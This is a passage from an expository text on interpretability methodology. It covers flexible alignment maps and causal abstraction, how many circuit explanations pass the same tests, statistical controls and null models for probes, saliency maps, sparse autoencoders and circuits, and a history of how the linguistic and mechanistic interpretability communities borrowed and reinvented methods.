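- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
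- Every layer gives each input its own activation vector.
- In every layer, some activation vector produces each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network gives the right total for three numbers but never computes a + b. Its activations still identify the whole input, so a flexible map can compute a + b from them and label the result S. When we paste in S from the source (4, 5, 6), the map has to turn the altered values back into an activation vector that makes the network output 12. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists, so the swap succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, computed a + b.

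Interventions were supposed to avoid this weakness of probes by showing what a network uses. With an unrestricted map, they don't.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps using small reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third. This difference had seemed to show where the network stores its variables, but it disappeared with the more flexible learned maps. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80 per cent.

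They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate value, the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, at every size. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover this result. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. Rotations followed the model's own performance much more closely and came near a perfect score only at the end of training.

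Two results limit this problem. One candidate algorithm for hierarchical equality, which starts by copying the first object, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, so a map of practical size does not fit every algorithm. More importantly, the maps for the indirect-object task worked on new sentences but did poorly when those sentences used names absent from training. A map that had found a general variable for name order should not depend on the particular names. Holding out whole categories of input, rather than just individual examples, is therefore a much better test.

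Rotations scored higher as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this makes rotations trustworthy but say they cannot justify it formally, and a rotation's score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. They proposed using control tasks, penalizing complexity and reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, but never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

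### Counting the explanations that pass

Limiting the map to simple forms does not guarantee a single answer either. In the exhaustive search described at the start, Méloux and colleagues considered only algorithms made of logic gates. An explanation had to assign each gate to neurons and specify which of those neurons' activations count as 0 and which count as 1.

In the cat-and-car network, unit A outputs 0 for neither object, 1 for either alone and 2 for both. If we put the dividing line between 0 and 1, A means "at least one object". If we put it between 1 and 2, A means "both objects". Only the first reading passes the consistency test in this example, because under the second, A and B would both mean "both objects" and together could not distinguish an empty photograph from one of a cat alone.

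In their network with two hidden layers of three units, far more explanations remained. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

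These totals overstate the disagreement by counting the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network with redundant pathways may contain both copies. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the copying network, whose calculation they compare to x − x + x. There are two ways to describe it as copying x, neither of which is a mistake. Different algorithms that pass the same test in the same network are harder to explain away. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

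It is not yet known whether large models have the same problem. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, which might constrain them in the same way. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone.

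### Restricting the mapping

In each of these cases, the algorithm does not determine which direction to swap, what kind of function to use as a map, or which neurons and dividing lines to assign to a gate, so the researcher has to choose. The more freedom the researcher has, the easier a match is to find and the weaker it is as evidence. But too narrow a search misses real structure. A search limited to single neurons would miss S in the adding network with two hidden units, and one limited to straight directions could miss quantities that a model represents along curves.

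Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with independent reasons to expect linear directions can restrict the map to rotations, while others may have to report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. Méloux and colleagues suggest applying the original theory more fully, which would require researchers to give a causal justification for leaving a component out. This requirement would weaken the case for the dormant direction in GPT-2, because patching the whole MLP layer did not have the effect that the explanation implied.

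Joshi and colleagues (2026) accept that some ambiguity will remain and propose that researchers state it. Each claim would specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions it allows and its equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish. After the first swap in the adding example, that class includes a + b, b + c and a + c. The second source reduces it to a + b. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

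Other methods narrow the class by using more varied data instead of a simpler map. One type of sparse autoencoder trains on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. However, it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in those pairs.

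## Statistics: controls, hypothesis tests and uncertainty

A flexible enough map can match an algorithm to a network with random weights, so a high score means little until we compare it with the score the same method gets when there is nothing to find. Statisticians use controls and hypothesis tests to make this comparison. Interpretability researchers often explain the need for them with an experiment on a dead fish.

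### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each. In a living brain, this signal reflects blood oxygen. The researchers tested whether each voxel's signal was higher while a photograph was on the screen than during rest.

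Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work (the null hypothesis). The researchers counted voxels that had p below 0.001 and formed groups of at least three. They found 16 among 8,064, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone should put about 8,064 × 0.001 = 8 voxels below the threshold. Finding 16 is not very surprising, because noise tends to affect neighbouring voxels together and so produces false positives in clumps.

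No voxels passed after either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. In the 2010 journal version, Bennett and colleagues argue that a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size cannot replace these corrections. They cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels yielded clusters in pure noise almost every time.

The study won an Ig Nobel prize. *Go Figure* notes that people often cite it as evidence that brain scanning is unreliable, although its message was only that researchers should correct for multiple tests. Many researchers did not make this correction. Bennett and colleagues found it in 193 of 260 relevant articles from one leading journal in 2008, and in only 9 of 42 presentations at a conference poster session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later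 count in which 41 per cent of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

### Testing a thousand components

A sparse autoencoder can have many more latents than the salmon scan had voxels. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 network components at a significance threshold of 0.05, and none is related to the behaviour being studied. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 will look significant. If the tests are independent, the probability of no false positives is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

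The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each component then needs a p-value below 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less. But such a strict threshold discards many real but weak effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of findings that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/1,000, and accepts every component up to that position. If the 80 smallest p-values are all below 0.004, all 80 components pass, because 0.05 × 80/1,000 = 0.004, whereas many of them might fail under Bonferroni.

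With a threshold of 0.05, more than 5 per cent of the findings can be false. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 components matter and the uncorrected test detects 80 of them. It will also flag about 900 × 0.05 = 45 of the others, so about 45 of the 125 findings, or 36 per cent, will be false.

Corrections also do not help a researcher who selects components and measures them on the same data. Bennett and colleagues warn against choosing voxels for their high correlation with a variable and then reporting that correlation, since the selection favours voxels where noise happened to raise it. Wu and colleagues' concept neurons, for example, looked much less selective on new data.

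*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) reproduces the dead salmon experiment with a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, though they would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. A probe trained on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

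No correction for multiple tests would remove that second result, because the random network's activations depend on the words in the sentence and so do carry information about sentiment. To learn whether training contributed anything, a researcher has to compare the trained network with a null model (a system that lacks the mechanism in question) rather than with guessing.

### Saliency maps from random networks

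Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for saliency maps. They first replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, working back from the output layer, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network could only guess on new images, so a map that explains how a classifier recognises things should look different for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

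The plain gradient map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map whichever layers had random weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Some other methods were harder to judge. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Its maps still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the maps' values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began. To see why the outline can survive, suppose four pixels of a handwritten digit have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and random weights give them gradients of 0.3, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.5. The products are 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.5, so the map outlines the digit and would probably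 convince a person looking at it, even though the weights are meaningless.

Whether guided backpropagation passes the sanity check depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object in the trained model and its map was visibly different from the random model's. The plain gradient also passed. When a picture contains only one object, an accurate map and an edge detector can highlight much the same pixels, so the original test is poor at telling them apart. Failing that test is still a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a method ignores the model.

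### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags. "Dog" might become a verb, and would remain one in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe has to memorise each word's label separately.

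They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a neuron.)

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

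The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly any labelling. Shrinking the hidden layer helped with this, while dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, did not. Dropout switches off random units during training. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

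Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that the first layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this layer may just make it easier to tell which word is present.

Other researchers objected to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise the labels of the training words and guess the most common label for new ones, which is a different kind of problem from tagging real sentences.

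In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked through prompts scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but a separate experiment had suggested the opposite. The researchers therefore questioned an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Activations that identify a word make its random label easier to learn, so part of the control score is due to the model.

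More recent work tailors the control to a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can read position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position doesn't help to distinguish the real labels from the shuffled ones.

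The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detect something besides position.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often cite readable labels for a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) latents as evidence in its favour. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an untrained network can also yield such labels. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies of each. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without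 the original word embeddings.

In one control, every occurrence of a word received a new random vector. The vectors for two occurrences of "cat" therefore had nothing in common, and the activations contained no consistent information about words.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other than to the control on reconstruction error and other common measures.

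The latents from random networks were not nonsense. One responded to the word "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "small". A random network can preserve this kind of structure, as a single linear layer shows. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The code z is unchanged and only the directions differ, so an SAE can still recover z. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear layers may also make activations sparser, but they did not determine which of these two effects explains the results for Pythia.

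A different measurement did separate the trained networks from the randomised ones. For each latent, they used entropy to measure how widely its activation was spread across tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in randomised models. Some latents in trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

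So the result counts against using average label scores as evidence of learned computation, though Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still find such computation in trained models. The scores also don't always overlap. Randomised versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. Another group found that SAEs recovered much more from trained chess models than from random ones. Language may be unusual in that a single word already carries so much meaning.

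### A test for any method

Saliency maps, probes and SAEs each acquired a control of their own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out one test for all of them:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Build B null networks, for example by drawing new random weights B times.
3. Apply the whole method again to each null network, including any training or searching.
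4. Count how many null networks score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 null networks match the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw alongside the B null networks, and its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value. With B = 20 it is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with B = 100 it is 0.0099.

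That makes the test practical for a single claim, but testing many claims takes many more null networks. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 for 1,000 components requires B to be at least 19,999. A standard alternative is to record the highest score across all components in each null network and compare the trained network's components with those maxima. This comparison accounts for the search across components, so B can stay small.

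The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 null networks. The first was sentiment again, with a trained BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones on any layer. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might detect it.

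In the second task, probes identified parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but this isn't evidence that they computed it, because much of it is already available from the words themselves and random layers preserve it.

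In the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the null networks kept the trained word embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains.

| Activations | R² |
|---|---|
| Trained embeddings, before any layer | about 0.45 |
| Last layer, with random layers | about 0.38 |

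A lot of geographic information is therefore present before the model does any processing, and random layers lose some of it. The trained layers do slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the trained model's score is about 25 standard deviations above the average null score. This is good evidence that the layers learn something about location, but it supports a weaker claim than the raw R² would suggest.

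### Choosing the null model

The sentiment and geography experiments test different things because they use different null models. Randomising all of BERT's weights tests whether training matters anywhere in the network. Keeping Pythia's embeddings tests whether its layers add to what the embeddings provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other null models, each suited to a different question.

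| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Is the result specific to individual units? |
| Labels shuffled | Would the method do as well with arbitrary labels? |
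| Partly trained network | Does the result appear only later in training? |

An unsuitable null model makes a significance test useless. Rotating a layer's activations is a sensible null model for the detector counts in *Network Dissection*, but it doesn't change what a linear probe can decode, so every probing result would look insignificant against it.

The comparison also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. Heap and colleagues found that copies of Pythia with new random weights, matched to the trained ones in mean and variance, resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia with its original starting weights did. They suspect the overall size of the weights explains this. A researcher who used only the starting weights as a control would have seen a larger difference and might have attributed it to learned features.

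The extra computation is seldom a good reason to skip the comparison, at least for methods applied to a trained model. Researchers can rotate activations or shuffle labels without retraining the model, and they can reuse activations they have already saved.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Circuits need a different kind of null model, because a random network usually has no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared circuits with random subnetworks of the same model. (This is a different group from the Shi and colleagues who studied superposition.) They began with three strict tests:

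- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. The researchers allowed the circuit to win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task, so its score on each example should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. To learn what an irrelevant connection looks like, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from those. They applied a Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections.

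The study tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the right answer was available. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in a program's documentation, also came from small transformers. The other two were the indirect-object circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which GPT-2 uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

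| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. The two circuits from GPT-2, the only full language model in the set, failed every test. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues could delete about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

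The circuits did better on two less strict tests. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so their faithfulness is not due to chance. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. The docstring circuit failed this second test when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model.

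One result casts doubt on removal as a test. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only when the researchers replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, not when they set them to zero (zero ablation). Replacing every activation with those values amounts to running the model on the other prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations leaves a mixture of activations from two prompts that the model would never normally encounter.

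A circuit passes the strict tests when the data do not reject it, so passing is easier with less data. Suppose a poor circuit beats the model on only 20 per cent of examples. In a sample of 10, it would typically win twice. A circuit that wins 40 per cent of the time, the lowest rate that the equivalence test allows, would win two or fewer times in about 17 per cent of such samples, so the test would not reject the poor circuit. With 20 wins in 100 examples, the corresponding probability is well below 1 in 10,000, and the test would reject it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests fail to reject a bad circuit, so the failures in the table are stronger evidence than the passes.

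### Variation from run to run

Researchers find a circuit using a finite set of prompts, and a different set might have led to a different circuit. Bootstrapping is one way to measure this variation. The researcher draws many new samples of the same size from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reruns the search on each. If two runs each return 100 connections and share 60, they contain 140 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 60/140, or 43 per cent. Both circuits may still be equally faithful, so the faithfulness figure that papers usually give may not reveal the difference.

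*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 analysis by Méloux and colleagues of variance in EAP-IG, an automated method for finding circuits, and reports that the circuits change with minor experimental choices. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues also found that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental setup. Paulo and Belrose showed the same weakness in SAEs by changing only the random seed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting a set of explanations compatible with the evidence, or at least how much the result varies over seeds, data and analysis choices. For a circuit, that could mean listing how often each connection reappears.

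Stable results can easily be mistaken for correct ones, though. Suppose a search for the smallest faithful circuit in the network with two sufficient pathways, A and B, breaks ties at random. It will return A in about half its runs and B in the other half, however many prompts it uses. This variation correctly shows that there is more than one smallest circuit. A search that always breaks ties in favour of the first unit will return A every time, so its result will look reliable even though it leaves out B.

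Statisticians have begun to take an interest in such problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review by twelve statisticians, lists explainable AI among the areas where their field could help. The review covers data with about as many variables as observations, or more. The random-BERT experiment produced data of this kind, with 768 activations for each of 300 sentences. The review warns that a method can give good estimates but wrong measures of their uncertainty.

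One tool the review mentions is selective inference, which adjusts a test when the same data suggested the hypothesis. That would suit a researcher who searches for the most selective neuron and then wants to test it. The review surveys research directions, so this is more a proposal for future work than a ready procedure for neurons or circuits.

### Exploration and better methods

Some researchers would say that a young field should explore freely and test later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees about exploration, and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from such tests. Hubel and Wiesel would have gained little from correcting for multiple tests when they were still discovering that cells respond best to bars of light. Strict corrections also discard real effects along with false ones.

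Exploratory results become a problem when a paper presents them as findings. Bennett and colleagues describe a reasonable compromise for brain imaging, in which researchers use a lenient threshold on half the data to choose a region, then test that region on the other half. Interpretability researchers can do this more easily because they can often write another thousand prompts and run the same model again, whereas neuroscientists have to pay for scanner time and recruit volunteers. I see little reason to make a claim about a specific head or latent without testing it on data that wasn't used to find it.

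A related objection is that the failures come from bad methods, and that researchers should improve the methods instead of adding statistics. This is partly right. Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting inputs with noise and corrupting them by swapping names single out different attention heads. Significance tests could not have shown which corruption to prefer, because the heads found with noise would have passed as readily as the others.

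But researchers also need a way to tell whether a new method is an improvement. For example, Sutter and colleagues cast doubt on the apparent advantage of flexible alignment maps over rotations by testing the maps on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines and probes with limited capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time.

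### What significance cannot show

A small effect can have a very small p-value. Pythia's layers scored about 25 standard deviations above their null networks on geography, but they improved the probe's R² only slightly. Even this small gain was many standard deviations because the null networks all scored nearly the same. Reporting only the p-value or the number of standard deviations would suggest that the model builds its representation of geography in those layers, when most of what the probe decodes is already in the embeddings.

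A large p-value also doesn't mean there is no effect. BERT's layers may well add information about sentiment that a linear probe and 1,000 sentences were not enough to detect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls beating a random network a low bar. In the network with two pathways, the circuits with A alone, B alone and both units are all perfectly faithful, so all three would get the same p-value against any null model. Using more null networks would make that p-value smaller but wouldn't help choose among the three circuits. Such a test compares an explanation with chance or with an untrained system, but researchers usually most need to rule out other explanations of the same trained network.

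What the test can show also depends on what the score measures. If the score is a probe's accuracy, a significant result shows that training made a property easier to decode, but not whether the network uses it. This is one reason Joshi and colleagues want every claim to specify the quantity it concerns, which statisticians call the estimand.

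## Which research communities borrowed what, and what they repeated

Researchers began comparing probes with random baselines in about 2018, but the field later had to learn much the same lesson again for sparse autoencoders. One likely reason is that the two methods became popular in different communities, which often didn't read each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of these communities in *Mechanistic?*, largely from the perspective of computational linguistics, because both had published interpretability research in that field.

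### Two communities

By 2016, computational linguists were analysing what neural networks had learned about language. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the series quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. The ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis in 2020. By then these researchers were already using probes, studying single neurons, mapping models' attention, and carrying out some interventions.

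The other community began in computer vision, with the Circuits project that Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill. Olah then co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where the project turned to language models in 2021. Many people who joined came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Often they believed that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger.

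Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, in chat groups and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some argued against publishing because the findings might help others build dangerous systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that this community may have read the linguists' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many linguists didn't know about the discussions.

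### Why Olah chose "mechanistic"

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he recalls that a senior colleague at Google Brain was so put off by saliency maps that the colleague declared "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to reconsider.

The contrast made sense in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method, but much less sense for language, where researchers had used them only occasionally and were already looking inside their models. Yonatan Belinkov, later a founder of BlackboxNLP, had written about internal "mechanisms" in a 2018 thesis, using the word in a sense close to Marr's algorithmic level. The mechanistic community has since returned to gradients, the basis of saliency maps, to estimate the effects of patching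 quickly.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that the word has acquired. They give different verdicts on three kinds of study:

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | Vig and colleagues' mediation study of GPT-2 | A linguist's probe, with no intervention | Anthropic's SAE features, with no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside a model | yes | no | no |
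| Broad technical: describes a model's internals | yes | yes | yes |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic community | no | no | yes |
| Broad cultural: any interpretability research on AI | yes | yes | yes |

The narrow cultural meaning excludes the only study here that meets the strictest technical definition in the table. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading member of the mechanistic community, avoided a strict definition and said the field differed in its "culture" and "research taste". He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

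Some researchers want a stricter definition of "mechanistic" that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work would not meet it. For example, induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" before. To meet the stricter definition, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into a prediction. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

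### How each discipline entered

Histories of the field say more about influential papers than about their authors' training. The papers show that the disciplines arrived by different routes.

**Neuroscience.** In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Sharkey compares collecting the images that most excite a unit with Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, and ablation with burning or cooling parts of a brain. But similar methods don't prove that one field took them from the other, and Sharkey admits that this view of the field is subjective. Some relevant neuroscience had little influence, such as David Sussillo and Omri Barak's 2013 analysis of the inner workings of recurrent networks, which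 process a sequence one step at a time. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey, suggests that others ignored this work because the method didn't apply to standard image networks.

**Causal inference** entered interpretability mainly through research on language. Mueller and colleagues trace early interventions to 2018, when Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to work out how to change a model's activations. Vig and colleagues brought in Pearl's mediation analysis in 2020. That same year, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts published their first intervention study at BlackboxNLP, and in 2021 Geiger, Potts and two others applied causal abstraction to neural networks.

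**Signal processing.** The mechanistic interpretability community made compressed sensing and sparse autoencoders central to the field between 2022 and 2024. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes the sparse autoencoder as an existing technique from signal processing. Sharkey places these methods in computational neuroscience, because Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to model the visual cortex. Both are reasonable, since the two disciplines had shared the methods for decades. In 2023 an anonymous critic complained that Anthropic should ground its research better in compressed sensing, but *Toy Models of Superposition* had already used the theory's bounds in 2022.

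**Statistics.** Researchers introduced controls one method at a time. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on randomised image classifiers in 2018, and Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes at a computational linguistics conference in 2019.

Linguists had therefore already argued at length about baselines and causal evidence when the mechanistic community took up sparse autoencoders.

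### Was it reinvention?

In 2023 several linguists complained publicly that the mechanistic community was repeating their work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov called a new paper on controlling models through their representations important, but said it ignored about five years of research. These posts show that some researchers were irritated, but they don't establish how much work was wasted, and the individual cases vary a great deal.

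Nanda's guide credited activation patching to ROME, a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on locating and editing facts in GPT models, but Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had both used the technique in 2020. The guide's error doesn't show that anyone invented patching twice. Belinkov co-wrote both ROME and the Vig et al. paper, so the ROME team included someone who knew the earlier work.

**Criticism of probes (three to seven years).** A 2018 study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman was among those showing that poorly designed probing experiments could make random representations look at least as informative as trained ones. Heap and colleagues made a similar point about sparse autoencoders seven years later. The mechanistic community had paid some attention to the problem by 2023, when Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer networks.

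The other main criticism was that decoding information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Giulianelli and colleagues had tested probes with interventions in 2018, and Elazar and colleagues did so more systematically in 2021. In 2024 Mueller and colleagues pointed out that sparse autoencoders are also correlational and need causal tests. This is the strongest case of repetition, because the earlier criticism applied to the new method almost unchanged.

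**Sparse codes for language (two to eleven years).** Brian Murphy and colleagues made sparse word vectors in 2012, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT in 2021. Sparse autoencoders for language models became popular in 2023. I would call this borrowing, since Amodei and Sharkey both present the method as an old one. But the linguist Shauli Ravfogel made a fair complaint in 2023 that many of the claims in a post using autoencoders had appeared before, and that the post failed to acknowledge much of the earlier work.

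Amodei credits the basic idea of superposition to a 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, published six years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Sharkey traces it back further, perhaps to Olshausen and Field in 1997. *Toy Models* added experiments showing when small networks begin to store features in superposition.

**Polysemantic neurons.** Neuroscientists had observed mixed selectivity by perhaps 1998, about eighteen years before Sharkey's earliest example of a polysemantic neuron in a deep network, which is from 2016. Olah began to stress the problem in 2018. Sharkey finds it curious that an idea widely held in neuroscience caused a crisis in interpretability, and thinks that more familiarity with computational neuroscience might have saved the community some time, but not a huge amount. This is one researcher's guess, though Sharkey helped introduce sparse autoencoders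 and has no obvious reason to play down the value of neuroscience.

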